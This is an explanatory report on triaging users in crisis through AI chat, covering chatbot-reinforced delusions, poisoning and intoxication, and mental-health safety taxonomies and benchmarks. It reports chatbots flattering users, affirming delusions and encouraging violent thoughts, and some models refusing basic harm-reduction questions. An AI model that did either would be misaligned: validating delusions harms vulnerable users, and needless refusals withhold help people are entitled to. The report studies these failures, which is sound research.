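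Religious and cultural beliefs need similar care. The American diagnostic manual, the DSM, does not count a belief as a delusion if others in the person's culture or subculture ordinarily accept it, such as an article of faith. Many devout people say God speaks to them in prayer, and people in some communities commonly blame misfortune on spirits or a curse. Many bereaved people briefly hear the voice of someone who has died. Bianca's belief that her mother visits her in dreams might be unremarkable by itself. Her case is urgent because of the instruction to die and her rapid decline.

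The assistant could ask whether the experience is new, whether people who share the user's faith find it strange, and whether the user has stopped sleeping or working. Religious content shouldn't lower the urgency. Someone who believes God has ordered them to hurt a child needs an emergency response, whatever their faith.

### What happens when a chatbot agrees

An assistant can also make a delusion worse by agreeing with it. *First Episode Mania with Delusions of Grandeur and Reference* (Østergaard, 2026) describes a man in his twenties with no personal or family history of mental illness. Over eight weeks of intense ChatGPT use, he became convinced that he had found a way to predict the stock market and protect Europe from American tariffs, and the chatbot repeatedly supported the belief. He went into hospital and later recovered. In *Substance-induced manic psychosis in which delusions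 were corroborated by a chatbot* (Shah and Morrin, 2026), the chatbot also contradicted medical advice.

Moore and colleagues studied 391,562 messages in chat logs from 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The chatbots flattered or affirmed users in more than 70% of their messages. Users expressed thoughts of suicide or self-harm in 69 messages, and the chatbot discouraged self-harm or pointed to outside help in only 56% of these cases. It encouraged violent thoughts in a third of the cases where users expressed them. One passage of the paper says 17%, but that seems to be the share in which the chatbot discouraged violence. Many participants came from a support group, so these figures describe conversations that went badly and don't show how common such conversations are. Most of the chats were with GPT-4o, an old OpenAI model.

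*DelusionEval* (Moore, Mock and colleagues, 2026), by some of the same researchers, tested newer models by replaying 589 real conversation histories from 18 of these harmed users. Another model scored the replies for 16 behaviours, such as endorsing a delusion. The original replies scored 86% on the delusion-related behaviours, compared with 64% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% for GPT-5.4. However, the researchers had deliberately selected harmful conversations, and GPT-4o scored only 50% when they ran it again on the same histories. About half of GPT-5.4's apparent improvement may therefore come from the selection, or from features of the original chats that the replay left out, such as memory.

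Longer conversations were riskier. With 350 earlier messages added, models failed to discourage self-harm 41% of the time after a user expressed suicidal thoughts, up from 30%. In its reasoning, one Qwen model often justified its replies by treating the conversation as creative writing or roleplay, although the user was serious. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* describes an experiment with simulated users in which chatbots were especially likely to reinforce delusions that the user only implied.

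*Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (2026) reports simulations of a mathematical model in which a chatbot that tended to agree could mislead even a perfectly rational user. Restricting the chatbot to facts reduced the problem but did not end it, because true statements can mislead when they are chosen selectively. Suppose a woman thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that her neighbours are spying on her. The chatbot mentions only facts that fit her suspicion, each twice as likely if the neighbours are spying as if they aren't. If she takes these facts as a fair sample, ten of them multiply the odds by $2^{10} = 1{,}024$, raising her estimate to about 50%.

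### Cause, amplifier or coincidence?

The best evidence on how often chatbots worsen psychosis comes from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, where clinicians searched the records of 215,712 mental health patients (*AI Psychosis More Common in Patients in Their First Episode*, Psychiatric News, 2026). Lee (2026) gives the counts in *'AI 정신병'이란 무엇인가*, a Korean article on the study. The researchers judged that chatbot use had worsened psychotic symptoms in 28 patients, or 0.013%. The chatbot had amplified existing distorted beliefs in 18 and triggered symptoms in 3 who had none before. Seventeen of the 28 (61%) were in their first episode, compared with about 18% of a small group of patients who used chatbots for everyday purposes.

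The true number is probably higher, because a patient's chatbot use appears in the record only if someone asks about it or the patient mentions it. The 0.013% is also a share of all mental health patients, most of whom weren't psychotic and some of whom may never have used a chatbot, so it doesn't measure the risk to a user who is already becoming psychotic.

Clinicians disagree about whether chatbots can cause psychosis in someone who would otherwise have stayed well. Østergaard thinks his patient's case supports the idea that chatbots can lead to severe delusions. But heavy chatbot use can be an early symptom, since someone who is becoming manic may stay up all night writing messages. Olisaeloka, Nunez and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial intelligence (AI) psychosis*, propose that a user's existing vulnerability combines with the chatbot's tendency to agree. *Psychosis in the Age of Large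 Language Models (LLMs)*, a review, notes that people have worked new technologies into their delusions for more than a century, but suggests that humanlike chatbots may make this more likely.

Researchers disagree about the term "AI psychosis". It isn't a recognised diagnosis, and Moore and colleagues prefer "AI delusions" because they consider it broader and because it names a symptom rather than a diagnosis. Case reports and hospital records can't settle whether chatbots cause psychosis, because they begin with people who are already ill. Researchers would need to follow heavy users from before any symptoms appeared and compare them with similar people who rarely use chatbots.

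## How is the danger from drink, drugs and poisons ranked?

A person who has swallowed something poisonous can feel well for hours before becoming seriously ill. The specialists who answer poison centre calls, mostly nurses and pharmacists trained in toxicology, therefore have to ask how the person feels now and predict how ill they will become. American centres handled nearly 2.1 million human exposures in 2024, according to the National Capital Poison Center's *National poison center statistics, 2024*. An exposure is any contact with a possibly harmful substance, so many of these people never became ill.

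### Home or hospital

The specialist's decision depends mainly on five facts:

- **Substance:** what it does to the body, and how soon.
- **Amount for body weight:** whether it exceeds the threshold for that substance. An amount that is harmless to an adult may endanger a toddler.
- **Time since exposure:** whether the worst effects should have appeared by now. Feeling fine after ten minutes means little.
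- **Symptoms:** anything more than mild symptoms usually means hospital, even if the reported amount was small.
- **Intent:** whether it was an accident.

Suppose a father finds his two-year-old daughter with an open packet of his tablets. Three are missing, though she may not have swallowed them all. The specialist assumes she did and compares that amount with the threshold for her weight. If it is below the threshold and she has no symptoms, she can stay at home, and the specialist may phone later to check on her. Some American guidelines let centres send a person to hospital if they would need watching overnight, because a sleeping family could miss the first symptoms.

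If the person took the substance deliberately, the amount no longer determines whether they need emergency assessment. The American Academy of Clinical Toxicology lists 16 guidelines on managing poisonings outside hospital. They typically send anyone with suicidal intent to an emergency department, generally whatever amount the person reports. Several apply the same rule to recreational misuse and suspected malicious poisoning. BMJ Best Practice, a reference work for clinicians, also calls for emergency assessment of deliberate ingestions.

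The American guidelines give this rule their lowest evidence grade, but there are good reasons for it. A suicidal person may understate the amount or leave out a second substance, and may be in danger of another attempt even if the first did no physical harm. Deliberate exposures also have worse outcomes. In the National Capital Poison Center figures, 7.6% of them led to major effects or death, compared with 0.3% of accidental ones. Deliberate exposures made up less than a fifth of the total but produced about six times as many of these serious outcomes as accidental ones.

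People who poison themselves deliberately may also get help later than those poisoned by accident. *Comparing intentional and unintentional poisoning among patients presenting to the emergency department* found that they arrived at a Lebanese hospital an average of 5.1 hours after exposure, compared with 2.8 hours for accidental cases. A few very late arrivals probably account for much of that difference.

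An assistant can adopt the rule on intent without knowing toxicology. If a user says they took something to hurt themselves, the case is an immediate emergency, even if they add that it wasn't much and they feel fine. The assistant has no reason to work out whether the amount was dangerous, and telling a suicidal user could help them plan another attempt.

### Are the people who stay at home safe?

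Two thirds of American poison exposures in 2024 needed only advice and observation where they happened. This figure understates how often people who call from home can stay there, because about 30% of cases come from hospitals and other health workers (Metz, Marsolais and colleagues, 2026, *Poisoning Prevention, Treatment, and Detection as Public Health Investments*). The Minnesota Regional Poison Center's *Annual Reports* show that 93% of residential cases were managed at home in 2025.

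*webPOISONCONTROL* (Litovitz, Benson and Smolinske, 2016) provides some of the most detailed evidence on outcomes. It describes an app that asks about the substance, amount, age, weight and time, then tells the user to stay at home, go to an emergency department or phone a poison centre. The app accepts only people without symptoms who swallowed a single substance, and excludes anyone who is suicidal, pregnant or seriously ill. In 9,256 cases, it told 73% to stay at home, 2% to go to an emergency department and the rest to phone.

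Users later reported what had happened in 2,118 of the cases sent home. About 82% had no effects, 1.4% had moderate effects, and none had major effects or died. When a study finds no events among $n$ people, the true rate could still be as high as about $3/n$ (the upper end of a 95% confidence interval), which here is 3/2,118, or roughly one serious outcome in 700 cases. This assumes that the two thirds of users who never reported back did equally well. Three quarters of all cases involved children under six, so the results are a poor guide to adults who have been drinking or taking drugs.

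*How Well do Online Triage Systems Agree* (Chary, Reid and Litovitz, 2026) compared webPOISONCONTROL and a simpler tool, PoisonHelp, with poison centre specialists on 800 low-risk cases. The specialists had sent 93% home, against 62% for webPOISONCONTROL and 17% for PoisonHelp. Agreement with the specialists, measured by kappa, was only 0.22 for webPOISONCONTROL and 0.03 for PoisonHelp.

These low figures mostly reflect caution. Of the 60 people whom the specialists sent to hospital, webPOISONCONTROL sent 5 to hospital, told 52 to phone a specialist and sent 3 home. Chary and colleagues judged that the specialists had over-triaged two of the three sent home and that the third needed only a non-urgent psychiatric assessment. Kappa counts "phone a specialist" as a disagreement, although it may be the best answer for an uncertain case. Both studies come from the centre that owns webPOISONCONTROL,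 and toxicologists entered the 800 cases, so the comparison doesn't show how well frightened parents would use the tool.

A few poison centres now also answer by text or online chat. At the seven that Metz and colleagues studied, the first contact averaged 13.5 minutes by chat and 16.7 by text, compared with 10.8 by phone. Staff moved 13.5% of chats and 10.6% of text conversations to a call.

### A severity score that comes too late

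The Poisoning Severity Score has five grades: none, minor, moderate, severe and fatal. WHO's *Poisoning Severity Score* (2007) describes a chart of symptoms, signs and laboratory results for each body system. The worst finding sets the overall grade, so a patient with mild nausea and life-threatening breathing trouble is graded severe.

Like other severity scales, the score doesn't measure urgency. Someone who has just swallowed a dangerous amount but feels fine would be graded "none". APAMT (2018), a toxicology conference programme, notes that the score was not designed to predict outcomes. Researchers often assign it afterwards, as in *Independent risk factors for clinically significant acute poisoning in children*, which graded each child on their worst condition during the hospital stay.

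The reliability of the poisoning severity score is also doubtful. *Should we be using the poisoning severity score* reviewed 40 publications and found that some had misapplied or altered the score, which made its reliability hard to judge. The French guideline *Management of pharmaceutical and recreational drug poisoning* advises against using the score in telephone triage because agreement between raters is poor.

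### Can the person be woken?

Clinicians usually measure consciousness with the Glasgow Coma Scale. It scores eye opening from 1 to 4, speech from 1 to 5 and movement from 1 to 6, for a total of 3 to 15. Someone who opens their eyes when spoken to (3), gives confused answers (4) and follows instructions (6) scores 13. The simpler AVPU scale records whether a person is alert, responds to a voice, responds only to pain, or is unresponsive.

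The Glasgow scale is hard to score consistently, even for emergency physicians. Gill, Reiley and Green (2004) had pairs of them score 116 patients within five minutes of each other. The two physicians gave the same total for only 32% of patients. They agreed on eye opening in 74% of patients, on movement in 72% and on speech in 55%. Of these three, a chat gives evidence only of speech, and that evidence is indirect.

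The French guideline accepts either scale in telephone triage if a trained responder is with the patient, but an untrained bystander needs plainer questions. Suppose a student asks an assistant for hangover tips because her flatmate is drunk and snoring loudly on the floor. Noisy breathing can mean a partly blocked airway, so the assistant should ask her to try to wake him by speaking loudly and shaking his shoulder. If he doesn't wake, or his breathing is slow or irregular, she should call the emergency services at once, because he could die if left to sleep it off.

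### When stopping is the emergency

A person who drinks heavily every day can become dangerously ill by stopping suddenly. Shaking, sweating and anxiety usually begin within a day of the last drink, and seizures typically come within two days. Delirium tremens, a state of severe confusion often with hallucinations and fever, typically begins two to four days after the last drink. Seizures and delirium tremens can both be fatal. Sudden withdrawal from some sedatives carries similar risks.

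Hospitals grade alcohol withdrawal with the CIWA-Ar (Clinical Institute Withdrawal Assessment for Alcohol, revised). A nurse observes tremor, sweating and agitation, asks about nausea, anxiety, headache and disturbances of touch, hearing and sight, and checks orientation, such as whether the patient knows where they are. Orientation scores up to 4 and the other nine items up to 7 each, for a maximum of 67. The American Society of Addiction Medicine treats scores below 10 as mild and scores of 19 or more as severe.

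The scale may not work well in a chat, even though seven of its ten items involve asking the patient. A confused patient can't answer reliably, and the total leaves out past withdrawal seizures, an important warning sign. A low score a few hours after the last drink may also mean only that withdrawal has barely started.

An assistant could easily make the serious mistake of congratulating a user who has decided to quit. If a man who drinks from morning to night writes that he poured all his alcohol away an hour ago, the assistant should ask when he last drank, whether he has symptoms, and whether he has ever had a seizure or become confused after stopping. A seizure, confusion or hallucinations now would make this an emergency. Otherwise he needs medical advice the same day, before he goes any longer without a drink, because a doctor may be able to arrange a safer way to stop.

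| | What a bystander could type | What needs an examiner |
|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | Whether the person wakes and makes sense | A reliable Glasgow score, the cause of the drowsiness |
| Breathing and circulation | Slow, irregular or noisy breathing, blue or grey lips | Oxygen level, blood pressure, heart tracing |
| Poisoning | Name on the packet, the most that could be missing, time, vomiting | Blood levels, organ damage without symptoms |
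| Alcohol withdrawal | Last drink, shaking, hallucinations, past seizures | A full CIWA-Ar score, other causes such as infection |

### Judging an intoxicated user in a chat

An intoxicated person's condition can change within minutes. Blood alcohol may keep rising after the last drink, so someone who is typing clearly may be unconscious half an hour later. The assistant can't detect this unless someone writes again, and a user who stops replying may have gone to bed or passed out. The assistant should therefore act early, while the user can still unlock a door or call a friend.

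The user may also be unable to judge the danger or follow advice. Drunk people often overestimate how capable they are, and someone who agrees to stay awake may forget within minutes. One short instruction is more useful than a long list, and a sober person in the room is more useful than either. Many sober people type badly, so spelling mistakes are weak evidence of intoxication, and the assistant should ask what the user has taken.

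Intoxication also raises the risk of self-harm and violence, because it weakens self-control and can deepen despair or anger. In a 2017 meta-analysis, Borges and colleagues found that the odds of a suicide attempt were about seven times as high after recent drinking. The same words can therefore call for different urgency levels. If a woman who described passive thoughts of death on Tuesday repeats them on Friday after a bottle of wine, she may need help that night. Her assurance that she won't act on them is also less reliable than when she was sober. Emergency departments often repeat a suicide assessment once the patient is sober, but they keep the patient safe in the meantime. An assistant can't do that, so it shouldn't wait for the user to sober up before acting.

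Someone who is drunk and furious with a former partner may also be more likely to become violent than their record suggests. The assistant should ask about self-harm, violence and physical danger separately.

### Fear of punishment, and help without it

All these judgements depend on the user saying what they took. People hide drug use because they fear the police, losing their children or their job, or a lecture from a doctor. ACEP Now's *webPOISONCONTROL is an automated online toxicology tool for patients* (2019) estimates that 4,000 to 9,000 Americans a day are exposed to a poison but don't phone a poison centre. Their reasons include embarrassment, fear of being judged, and a dislike of phone calls and queues.

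Harm-reduction services try to prevent deaths and infections among people who use drugs without requiring them to stop first. They may hand out clean equipment, check drugs for contaminants, or supply naloxone, a medicine that reverses opioid overdoses. People can use many of these services anonymously. Many American states have "Good Samaritan" laws that protect people from some drug charges when they call for help in an overdose, though the protection varies.

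An assistant can talk to people the way these services do. It can explain that it is asking what someone took because the ambulance crew will need to know, and leave discussion of the drug use for later. But it shouldn't promise that nobody will see the conversation or that the police won't come.

### Tests of assistants on drug questions

*Opportunities and risks of large language models in digital interventions*, a 2026 article, reported that no known study had evaluated language models as dedicated harm-reduction tools. Choo, Smith and colleagues have since published a test of four general-purpose models, *Evaluating Harm Reduction Advice From Large Language Models* (2026). In July 2025 they asked each model 12 questions about how to avoid infection when injecting drugs and how to find local services in the Australian state of Victoria. They marked the answers against advice from harm-reduction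 organisations. Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 87%, ChatGPT-4o 77%, a version of DeepSeek R1 22% and Llama 4 18%.

The two low scorers refused to answer the most basic question. DeepSeek's model also warned users against equipment that lowers the risk of infection. The researchers asked no follow-up questions, and two of them scored the answers knowing which model had written each one.

*Beyond Simulations* (2026) instead measured how often models gave enabling or potentially harmful answers to prompts about substance abuse. The rates were 31% for GPT-5, 54% for GPT-5.1 and 45% for GPT-5.2, compared with 9.9% for Ash, a chatbot built for mental health support. Newer models have since replaced all the general-purpose models in both studies.

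The same reply could score well in one study and badly in the other. Choo and colleagues give points for practical advice on using a drug more safely, but a test for enabling content might count that advice as harmful. A flat refusal would do well on that test but get no points from Choo and colleagues. Neither result shows whether a model would detect that the user was losing consciousness.

*K-Bench* (2026) comes closer, because its 200 test cases are multi-turn conversations, some about substance misuse. It tested 125 configurations of 33 models, and the best had combined risk scores above 95. The weaker configurations varied widely in how well they explored the risk. But the combined score also covers suicide, self-harm and domestic violence, so a model could score well overall and still handle intoxication badly.

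## What categories do AI developers and researchers use now?

Most schemes that AI developers and researchers use sort messages by subject. Few indicate how soon someone needs help, and most have no category for intoxication or physical illness. Their designers often built them for other purposes, such as blocking harmful content or grading replies, so even a scheme that serves its purpose well can be a poor triage scale.

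### One class for suicide and self-harm

Content moderation lists have the coarsest categories. Meta's *Model Cards & Prompt formats* describes Llama Guard 4, a model that checks what users and assistants write. The model's default list has 14 categories, from defamation to weapons of mass destruction, only one of which covers suicide, self-injury and disordered eating. It labels a message "safe" or "unsafe" and lists any categories the message violates. According to Microsoft's *Llama Guard 3 8B*, a page about an earlier version, developers can also use the probability of an "unsafe" answer as a score and choose their own threshold. Like OpenAI's moderation scores, this score measures the model's confidence that a message is unsafe, not how urgent the risk is.

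The categories describe what an AI model should not write, such as content that "enables, encourages, or excuses" self-harm, so they don't fit well with what users disclose. For example, the man in the first section who has decided to kill himself tonight isn't encouraging anyone else to self-harm. The list covers drugs only as crimes, and medicine only as "specialized advice" that a model should not give. If the student with the drunk, snoring flatmate asked for help, no category would describe the danger, but a reply with good first-aid instructions might count as a violation. Developers can rewrite the categories, so a careful developer could fix these gaps.

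### Which dangers to keep apart

Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues (2025), in *Between Help and Harm*, define six categories of mental health crisis, plus a "no crisis" label:

- **Suicidal ideation:** thoughts of wanting to die, from a passive wish to an explicit plan.
- **Self-harm:** deliberate self-injury with no intention to die.
- **Anxiety crisis:** sudden, intense fear or panic, with symptoms such as a racing heart, a tight chest and trouble breathing.
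- **Violent thoughts:** recurring ideas, urges or fantasies about harming others, including ones that frighten the user.
- **Substance abuse or withdrawal:** distress from cravings, being unable to stop, or severe withdrawal symptoms.
- **Risk-taking behaviours:** acts likely to cause serious harm, such as dangerous driving, picking fights or binge drinking.

This list separates self-injury from suicide, but it puts a passing wish not to exist in the same category as a plan to attempt suicide tonight. It has no category for psychosis. The two categories that mention alcohol and drugs describe dependence, withdrawal and reckless habits, so neither clearly fits someone who is losing consciousness from alcohol or drugs.

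The messages came from 12 public collections of counselling transcripts, forum posts and synthetic conversations, which held about 239,600 user inputs. Four experts labelled a sample of 206, and an OpenAI model, GPT-4o mini, labelled another 2,046. In the larger sample, about 60% of messages were labelled "no crisis" and 19% were labelled suicidal ideation. Only 21 messages contained violent thoughts and 19 described risk-taking, so results for those two categories are rough.

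*CRADLE Bench* (Byun, Lipschutz and colleagues, 2025) uses seven types of crisis: active suicidal ideation, passive suicidal ideation, self-harm, domestic violence, rape, sexual harassment, and child abuse or endangerment. Psychologists and a social worker labelled 1,020 Reddit posts, 600 of them for testing models. In the last four types, somebody else is harming the user. The woman whose former husband waits outside her office might therefore count as a case of domestic violence, while Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' list has no category for her. The message from the man who has decided to attack his former manager fits "violent thoughts" on their list, but it is "no crisis" in CRADLE Bench, which has no category for a user who may hurt someone else.

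CRADLE Bench also excludes danger to third parties. If a user writes that her husband choked a friend, the post gets no label. That rule keeps the labels consistent, but an assistant that copied it would ignore the student's flatmate.

About 10% of the CRADLE test posts have more than one label, but Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues allow only one per message. With only one label, an assistant would have to choose between suicide and withdrawal for a man at risk of both.

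Each CRADLE label is also marked "past" or "ongoing", with "ongoing" taking priority if both apply. This helps with the bereaved woman in the first section, whose suicide attempt was six years ago. But "ongoing" doesn't show how urgent a case is, because it covers both a man with a plan for tonight and someone who has wished to be dead for years.

Separating active from passive thoughts doesn't solve this either. Byun and colleagues count levels 4 and 5 of the Columbia scale as active and levels 1 to 3 as passive. But level 3, which covers thoughts about method, was the best threshold for predicting suicide in the Stockholm study, so their passive category includes people whom that threshold would flag. They also list mention of a method as a sign of active ideation, which conflicts with counting level 3 as passive.

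*TRUSTMH-BENCH* (Xiong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reuses the six crisis categories and adds a separate test in which models grade suicide risk on five levels from the Columbia scale. The test adds severity levels for one category but still sets no deadline.

### What counts as "safe"

Farinhas and colleagues use three labels for a user's message: safe, self-harm, and harm to others. The two unsafe labels are for imminent risk. "Safe" includes depression without suicidal thoughts, past trauma with no current risk, and figures of speech such as "drowning in work." In the training data for their MindGuard classifiers, it also includes passive suicidal thoughts if the person has strong protective factors, which make them less likely to act.

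Suppose a father writes that he sometimes wishes he didn't exist but would never leave his children. This counts as suicidal ideation under Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues' definitions and as ongoing passive ideation under CRADLE Bench's, while MindGuard could label it safe. All three labels are defensible, but a developer who combined the datasets would train a model on contradictory labels.

Farinhas and colleagues argue for a safe class, which marks conversations that can continue, because a mental health chatbot that shuts down a painful conversation may cut the person off from support. A coding assistant, by contrast, can refuse a malicious request without leaving anyone worse off. The two unsafe classes are separate because clinicians have different duties in each case. Clinicians work with a suicidal patient to plan for safety, while a threat to an identifiable person or the neglect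 of a child may trigger a legal duty to protect or report.

The defence is convincing for a therapy chatbot, but the name "safe" would be misleading in a general assistant, where it could cover chest pain, an unconscious flatmate and a new delusion that threatens nobody. The class also groups people who should see a doctor this week with people who need nothing.

### How far annotators agree

The four experts who labelled messages for Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues agreed with one another at a kappa of 0.55. They mostly disagreed about whether there was a crisis. When one expert chose "anxiety crisis", another chose "no crisis" half the time, and for risk-taking this happened 36% of the time. GPT-4o mini agreed with the experts slightly more than they agreed with one another, at 0.65. That level of agreement is good enough to label a large dataset cheaply, but it doesn't show that the model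 was right where the experts were split.

Two professionals independently labelled 60 posts in each of CRADLE Bench's first three rounds. In the third round, which introduced separate past and ongoing labels, mean kappa was 0.63. Byun and colleagues also report a mean of 0.96 on Gwet's AC1, a measure that assumes very little chance agreement on rare labels. For past passive ideation, AC1 was 0.97 and kappa was −0.02. Those values result when each person uses the label once, on different posts, so that they agree only on the 58 posts neither of them gave the label. AC1 can therefore be close to 1 even when annotators never apply a label to the same post.

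Agreement was much better on ongoing suicidal thoughts (a kappa of 1.00 for active ideation and 0.92 for passive) than on ongoing domestic violence (0.41). These figures are imprecise because they come from only sixty posts. In later rounds only one person labelled each post, so most of the data has no agreement figure.

MindGuard's test set has the largest apparent conflict, with 94.4% unanimity and a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.57. The first section attributed this partly to rarity, and the formula shows how:

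$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

Here $D_o$ is the share of pairs of labels that disagree and $D_e$ is the share that would disagree by chance. The three psychologists disagreed on 5.6% of messages. When one of three people dissents, two of the three pairs disagree, so $D_o$ is about 0.056 × 2/3, or 0.037. An alpha of 0.57 implies that $D_e$ is about 0.087. $D_e$ is low because only 3.7% of messages were unsafe by majority vote. With equal numbers of safe and unsafe labels, $D_e$ would be 0.5, and the same number of disagreements would give an alpha of 0.93.

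These figures also imply that, of the almost 90 messages at least one psychologist marked as unsafe, all three marked only about 25. A classifier trained or tested on the majority vote is therefore held to a standard that the experts themselves did not agree on.

The base rate also depends on whether one counts messages or conversations. In Farinhas and colleagues' test set, 3.7% of the messages were unsafe, but 25% of the 67 conversations contained at least one unsafe message. A developer who quotes a rate has to say which unit it is based on.

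### How well models apply the labels

On CRADLE Bench, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-5 each gave exactly the right set of labels for about 82% of the posts. The best open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, did so for 77%, and a majority vote of GPT-5, Claude and Gemini 2.5 Pro did so for 85%. Newer models have since replaced these. A psychologist rechecked only the 131 test posts where the human labels differed from those of GPT and Claude, which may have raised the models' scores slightly.

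Several common errors made a case look worse than it was. For example, GPT-5 labelled a hope of dying in one's sleep as active ideation. Models also tended to label any sexual incident involving a minor as child abuse, even when both people were children. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave no usable answer on 14 posts because a content filter blocked them. A developer would need to make sure that such a filter didn't keep the most serious messages from reaching the triage step.

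MindGuard's main advantage is fewer false alarms. When set to catch 90% of unsafe messages, the larger MindGuard model wrongly flagged 3.1% of safe messages, compared with 6.6% for Llama Guard 3 and 8.4% for gpt-oss-safeguard 120B. In a test set with about 42 unsafe messages, that means roughly 38 correct flags and 34 false ones, compared with 72 false ones for Llama Guard 3. In simulated conversations, adding the smaller MindGuard model to a GLM-4.6 chatbot cut the share of missed crises from 25.1% to 7.6%. However, GLM-4.6 also labelled MindGuard's training data and judged these results, so the benefit may be smaller if people judged them.

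Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues used their categories to grade replies. Five models answered each message three times, and GPT-4o mini scored the answers from 1 (harmful) to 5. The share of replies that got the lowest score ranged from 0.26% for GPT-5 nano to 2.8% for Grok 4 Fast. On self-harm messages, 17.5% of Grok 4 Fast's replies got the lowest score.

No reply to an anxiety crisis scored as harmful, but the scoring guide doesn't mention checking for a physical cause. It gives top marks for reassurance and breathing exercises. A tight chest and trouble breathing can also be signs of a heart attack, so a reply that calmed someone during a medical emergency could get full marks.

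### OpenAI's count of users in distress

Those datasets show how often a danger appears in material that researchers selected, while OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how often it appears in ordinary use. OpenAI wrote detailed guides, which it calls taxonomies, for three domains: psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms; suicide and self-harm; and emotional reliance on AI, meaning an attachment to the model that displaces a user's relationships, wellbeing or obligations. The guides describe the signs in each domain and what good and bad replies look like. More than 170 clinicians helped by writing replies, rating them or giving advice.

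| | Psychosis or mania | Suicide and self-harm | Emotional reliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users with signs in a given week | 0.07% | 0.15% | 0.15% |
| Messages with signs | 0.01% | 0.05% | 0.03% |
| Drop in undesired replies from GPT-4o to the updated GPT-5, as rated by clinicians | 39% | 52% | 42% |
| Desired replies on hard test cases, previous GPT-5 | 27% | 77% | 50% |
| Desired replies on hard test cases, updated GPT-5 | 92% | 91% | 97% |

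The weekly suicide-risk figure counts users with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, while the message figure also includes implicit signs and suicidal thoughts without intent. Some users appear in more than one domain, so the percentages can't be added to get a total. An automated grader scored the hard cases, which are conversations OpenAI chose because models tended to fail on them.

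The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* converts the weekly shares into about 560,000 people with signs of psychosis or mania and 1.2 million with signs of suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT has since grown to more than a billion weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026). If the shares had stayed the same, the totals would now be at least 700,000 and 1.5 million people, respectively. However, the shares may have changed, and they could be different for users of Claude or Gemini.

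OpenAI warns that small changes in measurement can greatly change estimates of something this rare. A detector that wrongly flagged one user in 1,500 would produce a figure of about 0.07% even if nobody had psychosis or mania. It could also miss people who hid their symptoms. OpenAI doesn't explain how it corrected for either error, so the figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude. A crisis service also can't use them to estimate how many people need immediate help, because OpenAI didn't divide them by urgency.

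The clinicians agreed on whether a reply was desirable 71% to 77% of the time, which OpenAI calls fair. They weren't rating how much danger the user was in. OpenAI doesn't report kappa, which corrects for chance agreement. If half the replies were undesirable, chance agreement would be 50% and kappa would be between 0.42 and 0.54. With a less even split, kappa would be lower.

### Attaching an action or a deadline

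A category is more useful for triage when it leads to a particular action. In *Identifying critical areas for safer mental health chatbot interactions*, Bolpagni, Fietta and colleagues (2026) listed problems from mental health triage scales and research on detecting illness in text. They then asked a panel of experts, nearly all Italian and most of them clinical psychologists, which problems a chatbot should watch for and the least it should do about each. Of the 52 panellists, 39 completed both rounds of questions.

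The final list has 14 areas. For suicidal thoughts, suicidal intent or attempts, and abuse, the chatbot should give contact details for crisis services. For nine others, including self-harm, addiction, psychotic symptoms and violence towards people, it should suggest seeing a mental health professional. It should offer self-help techniques for anxiety and listen sympathetically to users who feel isolated.

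The panel agreed strongly on how to rank the areas (Kendall's W = 0.78). But nobody labelled any messages, so the study doesn't show whether two people would assign the same message to the same area.

The actions also have no deadlines, so "see a professional" could mean tonight or next month. Harry, who carries weapons because he thinks his neighbours are impostors, would get that advice for both his psychosis and his potential violence, whereas the Victorian triage manual suggests calling the emergency services. The paper is also inconsistent about psychosis. It reports that the panel dropped hallucinations and delusions because a chatbot can't assess them reliably from text, yet "psychotic symptoms" ranks third on the final list. The panel had earlier split psychosis into two areas and may have dropped only one.

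Steenstra and Bickmore (2025), in *A Risk Taxonomy for Evaluating AI-Powered Psychotherapy Agents*, divide risks into immediate and potential, after interviews with ten psychologists and a lawyer. Immediate risks include suicidal intent with a plan and means, threats to others, and acute psychosis. In these cases, the chatbot should try to calm the situation, recommend emergency help and alert a human supervisor. Potential risks are changes from the user's baseline, such as a rise of more than one point on a ten-point scale of hopelessness. Tracking change could reveal a slow decline that no single message shows, but an assistant would need to know that baseline. Intoxication is only an optional addition for services that treat addiction. Steenstra and Bickmore had not yet checked the scheme against expert judgements.

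*Single-turn emergency psychiatric triage across 15 frontier AI chatbots* (Weilnhammer, Luettgau et al., 2026) uses the categories closest to a clinical triage scale. Its four levels are immediate assessment, assessment within 24 to 48 hours, assessment within a week, and routine care. It has no same-day level, so a person who should be seen the same evening has to be rated one level too high or too low.

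One set of 112 written cases combines types of psychiatric problem, including substance use and confusion with a physical cause, with types of risk. The risks include suicide and violence, but also physical decline, accidental injury, self-neglect, danger to dependants and harm from other people. Separating the problem from the risk allows the same delusion to have different urgency levels, depending on what the person might do.

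Fifty clinicians rated the cases, with five to eight ratings per case. Two clinicians who rated the same case chose the same level 63% of the time, and kappa was 0.50. That is close to the experts' agreement on the six crisis categories, although the mix of cases was different. On 62 cases, at least three quarters of the raters chose the same level. On another 48, all or all but one chose one of two neighbouring levels. The chatbots also rated their own confidence, but 96% of their ratings were "high", including those for every emergency they under-triaged, so a confidence field like this doesn't help an assistant decide when to ask another question.

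Tests of urgency in physical illness are largely separate. *BayesBench* (2026) sorts medical cases into emergency, urgent, routine and observation. It also marks each detail of a case, taken alone, as alarming, neutral or reassuring. This suits a chat, where a user may mention chest pain and only later add that it spreads down one arm.

In the table below, only Weilnhammer and colleagues' scheme has deadlines. It is also the only one that covers physical decline, though just in people with psychiatric or cognitive symptoms. Where other schemes mention alcohol or drugs, they mostly cover addiction and withdrawal, not people who are dangerously drunk or poisoned.

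| Scheme | Risk domains | Urgency | Time | Who is in danger | Confidence | Attached action |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meta's Llama Guard | Self-harm, violent crime | None | None | Not recorded | Probability of "unsafe" | None |
| Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues | Self-harm, violence, addiction and withdrawal | None | None | User or others | None | Guide for scoring replies |
| Byun and colleagues | Self-harm, violence against the user | None | Past or ongoing | User | None | None |
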